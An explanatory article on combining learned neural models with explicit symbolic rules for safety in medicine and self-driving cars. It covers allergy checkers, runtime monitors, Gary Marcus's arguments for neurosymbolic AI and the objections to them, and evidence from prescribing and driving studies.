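# Combining learned models with explicit rules for safety in medicine and autonomous driving

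## What are learned, symbolic and hybrid systems?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has two old traditions. In one, people write rules and facts for a program to reason from. In the other, a program adjusts itself to examples until its answers are right. The second tradition overtook the first in the early 2010s and underlies today's chatbots, image recognition and much of the software in self-driving cars. Neurosymbolic AI tries to combine the two. It has drawn particular interest in medicine and driving, where a single wrong output can kill someone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is one of its most vocal advocates. Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, thinks that adding hand-built symbolic parts "is probably a mistake", according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025).

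A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure fits to data. It is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Training repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour, and it is hard to work out from the weights. A symbolic system uses explicit rules, facts or formulas that people can read, such as an if–then statement or a table of drug interactions. In a hybrid (or neurosymbolic) system, learned and symbolic parts both shape the decision.

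An end-to-end system is a single learned model that maps raw input directly to action, such as camera images to steering. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Autonomous Decisions the Bias Variance Tradeoff in Self Driving Technology*, cite Tesla's description of its Full Self-Driving software as running "from photons to driving control decisions" with no hand-written code in between. Both write for Mobileye, a Tesla competitor. The older, modular layout splits driving into stages, which GM's *Compound AI* lists as perception, prediction and motion planning. A modular car can use a neural network at every stage, so it may still contain no safety rules.

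### An overturned lorry and a penicillin order

At about 6:30 am on 1 June 2020, a delivery lorry tipped over on a motorway in Taiwan. A Tesla drove straight into it and narrowly missed a pedestrian, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 218*. Traffic cameras had recorded another vehicle slowing down and going round the lorry. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) reports that the Tesla's driver said the car was on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that steers within a lane and brakes for obstacles. The video does not show why the Tesla failed to avoid the lorry, but it does show that such situations occur on real roads and that an ordinary driver can handle them.

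The medical example is a hospital patient with pneumonia whose record lists a penicillin allergy. Amoxicillin-clavulanate, a standard first choice for one common form of pneumonia, is a penicillin. An antibiotic from another family, such as levofloxacin, would avoid the problem.

A purely learned car would probably brake for the lorry if its training data held enough overturned vehicles, or enough objects that resemble one in the respects the network picked up on. Otherwise, nobody can say in advance what it would do. Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained a crash into an overturned double trailer by saying that without a stock of similar examples, the system "may have no idea what's going on". Marcus quotes the remark, from a Wall Street Journal video, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*.

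*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured errors like the penicillin order. It gave 16 language models (learned systems trained on very large amounts of text) 1,547 multiple-choice prescribing questions built from real hospital records. Two of the models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked a drug from the patient's own allergy list in 137 cases between them. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, directly before the question, 117 of the 137 errors disappeared. In those cases the models could evidently identify which drugs the allergy ruled out, but had failed to use the list when it appeared only far up in a long record. In the other 20 cases they chose a forbidden drug again. These are small, fast models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then a leading model, also prescribed enoxaparin, a form of heparin, to a patient with a documented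 heparin allergy.

A purely symbolic car would follow a rule like the one Marcus proposes, "don't run into big things". This rule applies to a lorry whichever way up it is. But to apply it, the car must detect that a big thing is in the lane, and a camera supplies only a grid of numbers. Nobody has managed to write rules by hand that reliably identify vehicles and people from such grids, so the purely symbolic car is mostly a thought experiment.

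Its hospital counterpart is ordinary prescribing software. The program looks up the drug's family in a table, compares it with the allergy list and blocks the order if they match. It catches amoxicillin-clavulanate every time, however long the record, if the table lists the drug as a penicillin. It cannot choose a better antibiotic unless someone has written rules for that too, and it misses an allergy that appears only in an old clinic letter. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes this weakness with incomplete information as "brittleness". In *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling*, Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that rule-based tools do only what their developers programmed, but count this partly as a virtue because anyone can audit them.

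A hybrid system divides the work between a learned model and explicit rules. In the car, a network turns the images into a statement such as "large stationary object, own lane, 80 metres ahead", and a written rule applies the brakes. In the hospital, a language model reads the whole record and proposes amoxicillin-clavulanate. A rule-based checker looks up the drug, finds the conflict and returns the order, and the model then proposes levofloxacin. Both systems still depend on the learned model's output. If the network misclassifies the lorry's white roof as open sky, the rule will not apply the brakes.

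### Hard and soft constraints

A hybrid system can treat a rule such as "Never order a penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy" as a soft or a hard constraint. For a soft constraint, the designers add a penalty to the training error whenever the model breaks the rule. For a hard constraint, the system enforces the rule on every output. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. Training with a penalty can produce a model that breaks the rule in a few cases in exchange for better answers elsewhere, and even a model that followed the rule throughout training may break it for a new patient. To enforce the rule, an explicit layer can check each output and then restrict, repair or reject it. Engineers call this layer a runtime monitor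 when it is a separate component that watches proposed actions during operation. For a self-driving car, designers can penalise simulated collisions during training as a soft constraint, or add a monitor that brakes whenever the planned path runs through a solid object as a hard one.

One antibiotic recommender for children's dental infections uses both. *Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model for Automatic Pediatric Dental Record Understanding* (2025) gives its training error as

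L = −log P(a\*) + λ(1 − S)

where P(a\*) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct antibiotic, S is a safety score and λ sets how much safety weighs against accuracy. That is the soft part. In use, the system also computes S for each antibiotic it is about to recommend, and rejects and regenerates any that falls below a threshold.

S is a weighted sum of three scores, for dose, allergy and interactions with other drugs. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of one third, and the threshold is 0.6. A drug that scores 1 on dose and interactions but 0 on allergy gets 0.67 and is accepted. The system enforces the threshold on every output, but the allergy rule is a hard constraint only if the designers choose weights and a threshold that reject a drug for an allergy conflict alone.

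### Perception, specification and verification

Perception is the step that turns sensor data or patient records into statements about the world. In a car, software combines data from cameras, radar and laser sensors into what Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* calls an "environmental model", chiefly the position and speed of other road users. The software always has some chance of missing an object, in which case sound decision rules do not help.

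Medical records may be wrong. Elkhalifa and colleagues report that about one hospital patient in ten carries a penicillin allergy label, and that fewer than one in ten of those labels reflects a real, clinically significant allergy. Many labels date from a childhood rash that nobody investigated. A system that read the records perfectly would therefore still repeat a false allergy label for most labelled patients.

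This affects the specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. A program can easily check the rule "Never order a penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy." What the doctor wants is closer to "Never give a penicillin to a patient who is allergic," which a program cannot check from the record alone. Patients with a penicillin-allergy label more often receive second-line antibiotics, which lead to more infections and longer hospital stays. Rules also get applied beyond their purpose. Many hospital systems warn surgeons against using cefazolin, an antibiotic related to penicillin, whenever a patient has a penicillin-allergy label. *Impact of silencing automated penicillin cross-reactivity alerts on perioperative antibiotic prescribing* cites one study in which 92% of patients without the label received cefazolin, compared with only 12% of those with it.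 When hospitals silenced such alerts, surgeons used more of these related antibiotics and adverse reactions did not increase. A driving rule would be too broad in the same way if it made a car brake hard for every large object its sensors report, including an overhead sign gantry.

Verification means showing, by proof or by measurement, that a system meets its specification. Engineers can come close to proving that the allergy checker does, because a computer can test every combination of drug and allergy family. RxEval's questions contain 969 different drugs, so with, say, 50 allergy families there would be 48,450 combinations. Engineers mostly have to verify perception by measuring it on samples, because no one can list every image a camera might deliver.

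Marra and colleagues point out that even a proven guarantee holds only relative to the formal specification and to assumptions about perception and the environment. In their example, a driving system must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. It may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since both call for the same action, and it will still pass every test of whether it stops. If someone then reuses the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights, nothing requires the vehicle to stop for people.

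For that reason, developers tie their claims to an operating domain, the conditions in which a system is allowed to act. For a car, these are places, roads and weather. Walford (2026) noted in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Waymo, the robotaxi company, took its cars off freeways in 2026 after some had entered construction zones. For a medical tool, the conditions are patients and drugs. PEN-FAST, a short scoring rule that identifies patients whose penicillin allergy label is probably wrong, comes from a study of just over 600 adults. In a later Asian group, it still rarely classified an allergic patient as low-risk, but its overall ability to separate allergic from non-allergic patients was modest (0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A safety case gathers all of this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

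### Why average accuracy is a poor measure

Of 100 patients with a penicillin allergy label, fewer than ten are truly allergic, so a program that declares all 100 safe is more than 90% accurate, yet it sends penicillin to every patient the drug could harm. Elkhalifa and colleagues therefore call naive accuracy misleading. They ask for the share of severe reactors the program catches and the share of patients it calls low-risk who really are. They also warn that wrongly labelling someone allergic is common and does damage that nobody notices, while giving penicillin to an allergic patient is rare and immediately visible.

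A better measure counts how often errors happen and how bad they are. For a car or a prescriber, expected harm is a sum over situations:

expected harm = Σ (how often the situation arises) × (chance of an error in it) × (harm the error does)

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test of medical advice that takes the severity of harm into account. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 real consultation cases, and the researchers worked out what could happen if someone followed an AI system's advice directly. Advice from 20 language models and four clinical tools that consult medical sources risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, even though language models now score close to the maximum on most standard tests of medical knowledge. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the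 severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a needed treatment, which a checker that only blocks forbidden orders would not catch.

Errors may also cluster in rare cases, which have few or no close examples in the training data (Marcus calls them outliers). Suppose an overturned lorry blocks the road on one trip in 100,000 and a car fails every time. Its success rate is still 99.999%. Another car with the same rate might only scrape a kerb now and then. A fleet of the first car making a million trips a week would hit about ten lorries a week, because every vehicle runs the same parameters and fails in the same way. An inspector who reviewed 1,000 random trips would have about a 1% chance of seeing any such failure. In May 2021 a man died when his Tesla struck an overturned lorry in Fontana, California, though CBS News' *Federal Officials Now Investigating Deadly Tesla-Involved Crash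 On May 5 In Fontana* says it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) argues that adding data and computing power would take too long to reach very low error in rare, dangerous scenarios. The paper comes from Mobileye, which has its own method to promote, but the lorry arithmetic holds whichever method is best.

### One name for many designs

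The term "hybrid" covers many different designs. De Smet (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, observes that the field has no generally accepted formal definition, and Marcus describes "a very large universe" of designs, mostly unexplored. The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted them into six types, which d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) set out in *Neurosymbolic AI*. The first is ordinary deep learning whose inputs and outputs are symbols, such as text, and it includes plain chatbots. In another type, a neural network guides a symbolic search, as in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which searches through possible moves. A third type uses a logical rule as a soft constraint during training, so the system need not contain a separate rule when it runs. Kautz's sixth type, a network that does true symbolic reasoning internally, did not yet fully exist in 2020.

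Evidence for one of these designs does not automatically apply to another. Jiayuan Mao, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined a network that recognises objects with a symbolic program that answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By her account in Scientific American, a pure network would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, and the hybrid needs a tenth of that. This is good reason to expect that design to need less data, but it does not show whether a runtime monitor would have stopped the car in Taiwan. Similarly, a trial of a prescriber trained with an allergy penalty does not show that a checker attached to a different model works, and a checker that worked well with one perception network needs new evidence when a company replaces that network.

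## Why do Gary Marcus and others say that learning alone is not reliable enough?

Supporters of hybrid systems favour different designs, but most of them give the same reason for wanting a symbolic part at all. Marcus has argued for one since the 1990s, first in work on how children learn language and later about cars, chatbots and medicine. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learned model does well on cases close to its training data and unpredictably on cases far from it.
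2. Roads and hospitals keep producing cases far from the training data, however much data a company collects.
3. A rule about a whole class of things covers every member of the class, including members nobody has seen.
4. Nobody knows another dependable way to cover unseen cases.
5. So a system that people can trust on roads and in hospitals needs such rules as well as learning.

### A network that could not copy odd numbers

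In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) illustrates the claim about training data with an experiment he first published in 1998. He trained a small neural network to copy a four-digit binary number from its input to its output. Every training example was an even number, such as 0010, 1000 or 1010, so the last digit was always 0. The network then copied new even numbers such as 1110 and 0110 correctly. Given the odd number 1111, however, it typically produced 1110, and it turned 0011 into 0010. People who see the same few examples copy the odd numbers without trouble. Adding layers, or units to a layer, did not help the network.

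The cause lies in the training procedure. Backpropagation, the standard method, changes each weight by

Δw = −η · δ · x

where x is the signal entering the connection, δ measures how much the unit at the far end contributed to the error, and η sets the size of the step. The last input digit is always 0, so x = 0 on every connection that leaves it, and those weights never move from their random starting values. Meanwhile the output unit for the last digit has the target 0 every time, so training pushes it towards 0 whatever the other digits are. That unit has its own weights, and nothing carries over to it from the three units beside it that have learned to copy.

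A programmer would write "for every position i, output digit i equals input digit i". The variable i can stand for any position, so the instruction works for the fourth digit even if no example had a 1 there.

The network's answer was logically consistent with its training examples, which fit "copy three digits, then write 0" exactly as well as "copy everything". It lacked the human preference for treating all four positions alike, but designers can build that in. A network that used the same weights at every position would learn from the first three digits how to copy the fourth. Many image-recognition networks share weights this way, a technique called convolution. Marcus accepts that fixes exist for his particular puzzle, but he counts convolution as support for his view because it is knowledge that people supplied before training began. The experiment therefore shows that a network can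 fit its examples perfectly and still extend them in a way its makers never intended, but not that every network will.

Larger systems of the 2010s made similar errors. Marcus's examples include an image classifier that recognised school buses but not one tipped on its side on a snowy road, and a program that played the video game Breakout well until experimenters moved the paddle up by a few pixels. A system trained on arithmetic correctly added as many as six 1s but failed with seven or more.

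### Rare cases and big things

Marcus mostly cites individual incidents to support the empirical claim that rare cases never run out. In August 2023 California regulators allowed the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo to operate around the clock across San Francisco. Within a week, one driverless car had got stuck in concrete and ten others had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus added the concrete incident to a list that already included a Tesla's collision with a parked jet, and he expected the same pattern in "automated doctors". The list shows that strange cases occur, but not how often. Human drivers also handle some strange cases badly, so a car could fail on some rare cases and still do less harm than the people it replaces. Mobileye has stated the claim statistically, which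 makes it easier to test.

The rule "don't run into big things" means that for any object x, if x is large and in the car's path, the car should not drive into x. Here x can be an overturned trailer, a parked jet or a fallen tree. Marcus compares this with English verbs. He and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in the early 1990s that people memorise irregular past tenses such as "sang" and apply a rule, "add -ed", to the rest. That is why a reader can understand "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev" at first sight, even though the verb is unlike any they have seen before. Similarly, a pocket calculator multiplies large numbers correctly because its method does not depend on which numbers anyone has multiplied before.

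The rule still depends on perception to find an x, but this requires less than classifying the object. The car only has to detect that something large and solid is ahead, not recognise it as a trailer, and a laser scanner can measure the distance to a surface without identifying the object. Judging whether something is large and solid can still be difficult, since a scanner can also pick up a bank of steam.

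The claim that nobody knows another dependable method is the easiest part of the argument to overturn, because one new kind of learned system could disprove it. Marcus made a similar claim in 2020, calling operations over variables "the only known solution", though a partial one.

### The four steps

The 2020 paper lists four things that Marcus thinks a dependable AI would need. The first is a hybrid architecture, which combines learning with the basic tools of all ordinary software: variables, the values they can take, bindings that assign values to variables, and operations that work on any value.

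The second is a large store of knowledge, much of it general and causal. For example, if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's shape or contents. Marcus, Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue wrote down general statements about containers, such as that two distinct objects cannot overlap in space, so that a program could work out that water in a lidded kettle can leave only by the spout, even if the kettle looks like no other. Marcus expects machines to learn most of their knowledge, but wants them to start with built-in frameworks for time, space and causality.

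The third step is reasoning, which derives particular facts from general ones. A system that stores the fact that all humans are mortal does not also need to store that Plato, Aristotle and Euripides are mortal. The fourth is what psychologists call a cognitive model, a running record of particular people and things, their properties and how these change. For example, a reader who learns that a shelf holds two books, and then that someone has added a third, updates their record of the shelf.

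The lorry in Taiwan shows how the steps would fit together. The hybrid architecture lets the car apply a braking rule to an object it has never encountered. General knowledge includes the fact that overturned lorries have drivers, who may have climbed out. Reasoning from that fact leads to the conclusion that someone may be standing in the road nearby. The cognitive model keeps track of a man the cameras detected two seconds ago who is now hidden behind the cab.

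Marcus makes two claims, which he seldom separates. The broad one is that human-like general intelligence requires symbols. The narrow one is that a machine that can kill people needs some explicit rules around what it has learned. The narrow claim could be true even if the broad one is false. Nobody has built a car with human-like general intelligence, and a hospital's allergy checker doesn't need it, since the checker uses variables and a table. Most of the famous evidence on both sides concerns the broad claim.

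### Two later versions of the argument

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) list six limits of purely neural models. They reason poorly about structured problems, need a lot of data, do not easily incorporate expert knowledge, are hard to explain, offer no guarantees, and perform worse when conditions drift away from the training data. Much of the evidence cited for weak reasoning dates from 2022 to 2025 and concerns models that newer ones have surpassed. The points about guarantees and drift remain stronger.

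The lack of guarantees follows from how these models produce an answer. A network that chooses among drugs usually computes a score zᵢ for each drug i and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An exponential is never zero, so a forbidden drug always has some probability, and nothing in the formula prevents it from having the highest one. Training can make this very unlikely, but a rule that removes the drug from the options before the model selects one makes it impossible, provided the allergy list is correct.

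Rules and learned models are more evenly matched in handling drift, when facts change after training. When regulators approve a new penicillin, a pharmacist can add one line to the checker's table, while a trained network's weights stay the same. But someone can also describe the new drug in a language model's instructions, which was not possible with the networks of 1998. Whether the model then uses that information every time has to be measured.

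Belle and Marcus say that hybrids are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient. They also concede that soft constraints may fail after training, and that formal methods may miss harms nobody can quantify.

Small errors build up when a language model reasons through a long problem step by step, argues Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), a computer scientist who works on extracting rules from networks, in *Neurosymbolic AI: towards sound reasoning and causal learning*. If each step were right 99% of the time and errors were independent, a chain of 100 steps would be right only about 37% of the time. A program that applies symbolic rules does not accumulate errors in this way. It can conclude that A implies D from "A implies B", "B implies C" and "C implies D", and it can extend the chain to any number of steps.

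His remedy is to train a network a little, extract rules from it, reason about them, put the results back into the network, and repeat the cycle. For example, from a network that learns to compare towers of blocks, someone might extract the rule that if X is taller than Y and Y is taller than Z, then X is taller than Z. That rule holds for towers of any height, and also for handwritten digits compared by size. This approach would be attractive in medicine because a pharmacist could read an extracted rule and correct it before anyone relied on it.

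The 37% figure is too pessimistic for current models, which check and revise their own steps. Symbolic reasoning can also fail, because correct deductions from a false premise can lead to false conclusions. For example, the rule "a penicillin label implies an allergy" is false for most patients who carry the label. D'Avila Garcez himself calls extracting rules from trained networks the main bottleneck, and thinks it may be impossible for networks as large as today's language models. Extracted rules also only approximate the network, so a proof about the rules does not necessarily hold for the network.

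### The bitter lesson

The best-known objection comes from Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton concluded from 70 years of research that general methods which exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on people's knowledge of a subject. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had gone further in 2018, telling a G7 audience that building hybrids was like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of making an electric car.

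Marcus replied in 2020 that Sutton's examples came from closed tasks such as board games, object classification and speech recognition, whereas common sense is open-ended. That reply is weaker now because language models have since made great progress on open-ended tasks, largely through more data and computing power.

Sutton and Marcus disagree less about symbols than their rhetoric suggests. Sutton credits "search and learning" with the victories, as Scientific American reports, and Marcus counts search through a tree of possible moves as a symbolic method. Stockfish, the strongest chess program when the magazine's article appeared in 2025, combines such a tree with a neural network. Sutton rejects handcrafted human knowledge, but his evidence is about which systems perform best overall. A hospital that adds an allergy check wants to prevent one kind of error, not improve the model's overall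 performance. The history of chess programs has little bearing on whether the check prevents that error.

### Can logic and gradients mix?

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, objects that logical reasoning is incompatible with gradient-based learning because it is "discrete and non differentiable". Gradient-based training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the error. Suppose a car has the rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than 30 metres", and the network estimates 50 metres. Changing the estimate to 49.9 doesn't change the decision, so the slope is zero and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights, even if the true distance was 20 metres.

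Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, calls LeCun's objection "a failure of imagination" and points to two Google DeepMind systems in which a language model proposes steps in a proof and a symbolic engine verifies them. Another way around the problem, used by hybrids called logic tensor networks, is to replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, which gives training a gradient to follow. But a rule learned this way is again a soft constraint. LeCun's objection therefore applies to designs that train a network through its rules, but not to a runtime monitor, which acts after the network has finished and needs no gradient.

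### What Cyc cost

Someone also has to write the rules. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to state common sense in formal logic, with entries such as "a daughter is a child" and "people love their children". Cyc now holds more than 25 million such statements. Marcus, who admired Lenat and wrote a paper with him, says the work took thousands of person-years and the payoff "has not been compelling". At its best Cyc could draw subtle conclusions about the plot of *Romeo and Juliet*, but only after people had translated the story into logic.

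Another problem is that common-sense rules have exceptions. Some people do not love their children, and seeing someone you love does not always make you smile. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics "is almost surely a bad idea".

Marcus argues that machines should learn most of their knowledge from data and text, but that they also need a way to hold rules and exceptions together, as people do with "birds fly" and penguins. He does not say how to build this, and in 2020 he knew of no system that could learn general statements like those about containers. For their 2023 paper, he and Lenat asked the language model GPT-3 to translate an English question into Cyc's formal language. The result looked right at first, but it had the date touching the blue object in the question. Language models have since become far better at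 writing formal code, so building a rule base probably takes much less work now, though someone must still check the rules.

Writing rules takes less work in a narrow domain. A hospital can stop penicillin orders for patients with a penicillin allergy using a drug table and people to maintain it, rather than 25 million statements. Exceptions to the rules cause more trouble than the number of rules. For example, hospitals found that allergy alerts steered surgeons away from cefazolin for patients who could safely have had it.

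### Use symbols where they help

Kaelbling thinks that symbols let a robot carry knowledge from one situation to another, with some loss of accuracy where exceptions are common, and that engineers should use them only where they help. "I'm a magpie," she told the magazine, and she called the argument between the two camps a distraction.

Marcus would accept most of Kaelbling's view, and has written similarly about using different tools for different jobs. But he holds that every dependable system will need symbols, while she allows that they will add nothing in some tasks. Her view is the more useful starting point for medicine and driving because it replaces a dispute about the nature of intelligence with questions that experiments can answer. For example, an engineer can test a prescribing system with and without its allergy check and compare the harm each version causes. Waymo rejects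 purely end-to-end driving, but that does not commit the company to any theory of mind.

### What the progress in mathematics shows

Most of Marcus's evidence against language models in 2020 came from GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. In one test, someone had dropped clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, and GPT-2 wrote that the clothes were "at my mom's house". In another, it gave seventeen as the answer to six frogs minus two plus three. Marcus predicted that systems without explicit internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Current language models answer such questions easily. Either the prediction was wrong, or the networks have formed internal models of the world through training alone, which he doubted they could do.

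Mathematics is a harder test. In 2024 the two DeepMind hybrids reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but as Marcus pointed out, people first had to translate the problems into formal language. In 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Each solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language from the question to the written proof, without a formal proof system. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem, with no published solution to memorise, that he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

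These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only retrieve answers to problems close to those they have seen. In any sense that matters to a mathematician, Marcus's 2024 claim that reasoning through a problem is something language models "literally don't do" is no longer tenable.

The gold-medal results show less about reliability than about ability. Both models failed to solve the sixth problem, and it took expert graders to establish that their proofs for the other five were sound. A hospital needs to know how often a model fails at tasks it can do, which a solved problem does not show. The prescribing models in RxEval, for example, could apply an allergy list but did not always do so.

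Many of the AI-written proofs of 2026 came with a version in Lean, a symbolic program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Lean rejects faulty proofs no matter how many the model produces, so a reader has to trust only Lean and the wording of the theorem. The wording matters because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The model supplies the ability and Lean supplies most of the reliability, the same division of labour as between a language model and an allergy checker. These proofs are good evidence for the narrow claim that explicit checks can make an unreliable source of answers reliable.

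Checking a model's output with a proof checker such as Lean does not carry over fully to medicine and driving. A patient's condition, unlike a theorem, cannot be stated completely in formal language. Lean can certify that a whole proof is correct, but a program can certify only that a treatment breaks none of the rules someone has written down. When Lean rejects a proof, the model uses some more computing time and tries again. A car at motorway speed has a fraction of a second to find another option, and it keeps moving even if a monitor rejects them all.

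### Does calling Python make a model neurosymbolic?

Marcus sees much of the recent progress as a vindication of his side. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) points out that OpenAI's o3 can write and run a Python program. The Python interpreter is a symbolic system, so he calls o3 neurosymbolic "by definition" when it does this. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who calls this the universally accepted usage of the term.

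One of Marcus's examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of rings between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger ring on a smaller one. A stack of n rings needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight rings need 255. Apple researchers found in 2025 that language models forbidden to use code broke down at about that size. Another group got much better results by letting models such as o3 write a program. To move n rings, the program moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the n − 1 back on top. Since n is a variable, the same few lines solve a stack of any height.

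He also cites the results of xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The model scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. But the tools included web search as well as code, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from symbolic computation. Later models have scored far above both figures, which also weakens his argument that the chart showed pure scaling was running out.

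In 2026 Marcus made a bolder claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after part of its source code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he describes a central file of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep, and concludes that the agent is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. The file does show that Anthropic's engineers wanted some steps to run the same way every time. But the conclusion about scaling does not follow, because nearly all software is full of if–then branches, including web browsers and the programs that train neural networks. Someone would have to run an old model inside the new software and a new model inside the old software to find out what the branches contribute, and Marcus reports no such comparison.

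Other advocates are more careful about what counts as neurosymbolic. D'Avila Garcez says that a neural network is not neurosymbolic just because it runs in Python, nor is a chatbot just because its input and output are symbols. He does count a system that executes programs written by a language model. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

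On the broadest definition, which counts running a program as using symbols, the claim that AI needs symbols is weak. Human programmers also do far better work with a Python interpreter than without one, and nobody concludes that their brains are badly designed. A model that solved hard problems directly, without writing a program, would still refute the claim. In 2024 models did not seem close to doing this on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns on coloured grids. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, reached 50% by having the model write programs and revise some of them after seeing their output. The previous best on a similarly difficult set was 34%. In contest mathematics, the gold medals of 2025 come close to refuting the claim. Marcus can answer that "reasoning" models borrow search and repeated attempts from symbolic AI, but by that standard almost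 every current system is a hybrid and no result could refute his thesis.

Calling a system neurosymbolic, under any of these definitions, does not show that it prescribes safely. Suppose a model writes a program to calculate a child's dose at 15 milligrams per kilogram. A child who weighs 20 kilograms should get 300 milligrams. If the model misreads a recorded weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, Python will still multiply correctly and return 660 milligrams, more than double the right dose. This system is neurosymbolic in Marcus's sense, and he acknowledges that the code still comes from a system that depends on similarity to its training examples. A safety engineer would ask who wrote the rule, whether the system applies it to every output, and whether the learned part can skip it. A model that decides for itself whether to write a program, and what to put in it, writes its own rule and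 can skip it, so there is no guarantee that the rule applies to every output.

### What would count against the thesis

In 2020, Marcus said he would call it "a defeat for symbol-manipulation" if researchers took apart a perfectly working neural network and found nothing in it that corresponded to variables, bindings or operations over them. If they did find such parts, he would count it as a victory for both symbols and neural networks, whatever the designers had intended.

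This test is hard to carry out because nobody can yet analyze a large network so completely. Its result would also be odd if a network acquired something like variables purely from data. Marcus would count that as support for symbols, even though learning alone had been enough and a hospital that bought the network would not need a separate rule.

Researchers could test the narrow claim about safety more simply by running the same learned model with and without an explicit checker, on cases chosen after training because they differ from the training data. They would count the severe harm in both arms, including harm caused when the checker blocked a correct action. If the model alone did no worse over enough cases, the claim would fail for that use, and the same result across many uses would largely refute it.

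In early 2026, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues at Tufts University ran a similar experiment in which robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi using blocks. They compared a hybrid, which used a neural network to recognize patterns and a symbolic planner to choose moves, with two purely learned models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports that the hybrid succeeded in 95% of attempts with three blocks, compared with 34% for the better learned model. With four blocks, which was new to the hybrid, it succeeded in 78% of attempts, while the learned models never finished. The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy.

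Marcus notes that the researchers built this hybrid specifically for this task and that a hybrid approach doesn't solve every problem. The planner's method works for any number of blocks, so the fall from 95% to 78% probably came from other sources of error, such as perception or grip, as the sequence grew from seven moves to 15. The hybrid still clearly beat those two models on that puzzle. If a later learned model trained only on three blocks matched the hybrid on four, and then on five and six, Marcus would lose one of his best examples.

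## How much experience would a learned system need to handle rare dangers?

Marcus's list of strange accidents does not show how many kinds of rare case there are or how long a company would need to collect them. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies carmakers with driving systems, have tried to quantify this since 2016. They argue that a car built from meaningful parts, such as a vehicle detector and a braking rule, needs far less data than one trained end to end. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells systems built this way, but its mathematics is public, so anyone can check the assumptions.

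### Bias and variance

A learned system's design may be too simple to represent the right behaviour, however much data it gets. Statisticians call the resulting error bias. A more flexible design may instead fit accidents of its training data, so that it would have behaved differently if trained on another sample. Statisticians call this error variance. *Autonomous decisions* (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz, 2024) treats a system's total error as the sum of the two. Restricting the design usually lowers variance and raises bias.

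A modular car has such a restriction because it decides how to drive from its environmental model, a list of road users, lanes and obstacles, rather than from the images. If the list doesn't record where a pedestrian is looking, the car can't learn to use that clue, however much data it has. An end-to-end network can in principle use anything in the image, but it has to learn from examples which pixels matter. Sharing weights across positions is another restriction that lowers variance, and it would have helped Marcus's 1998 network to copy odd numbers.

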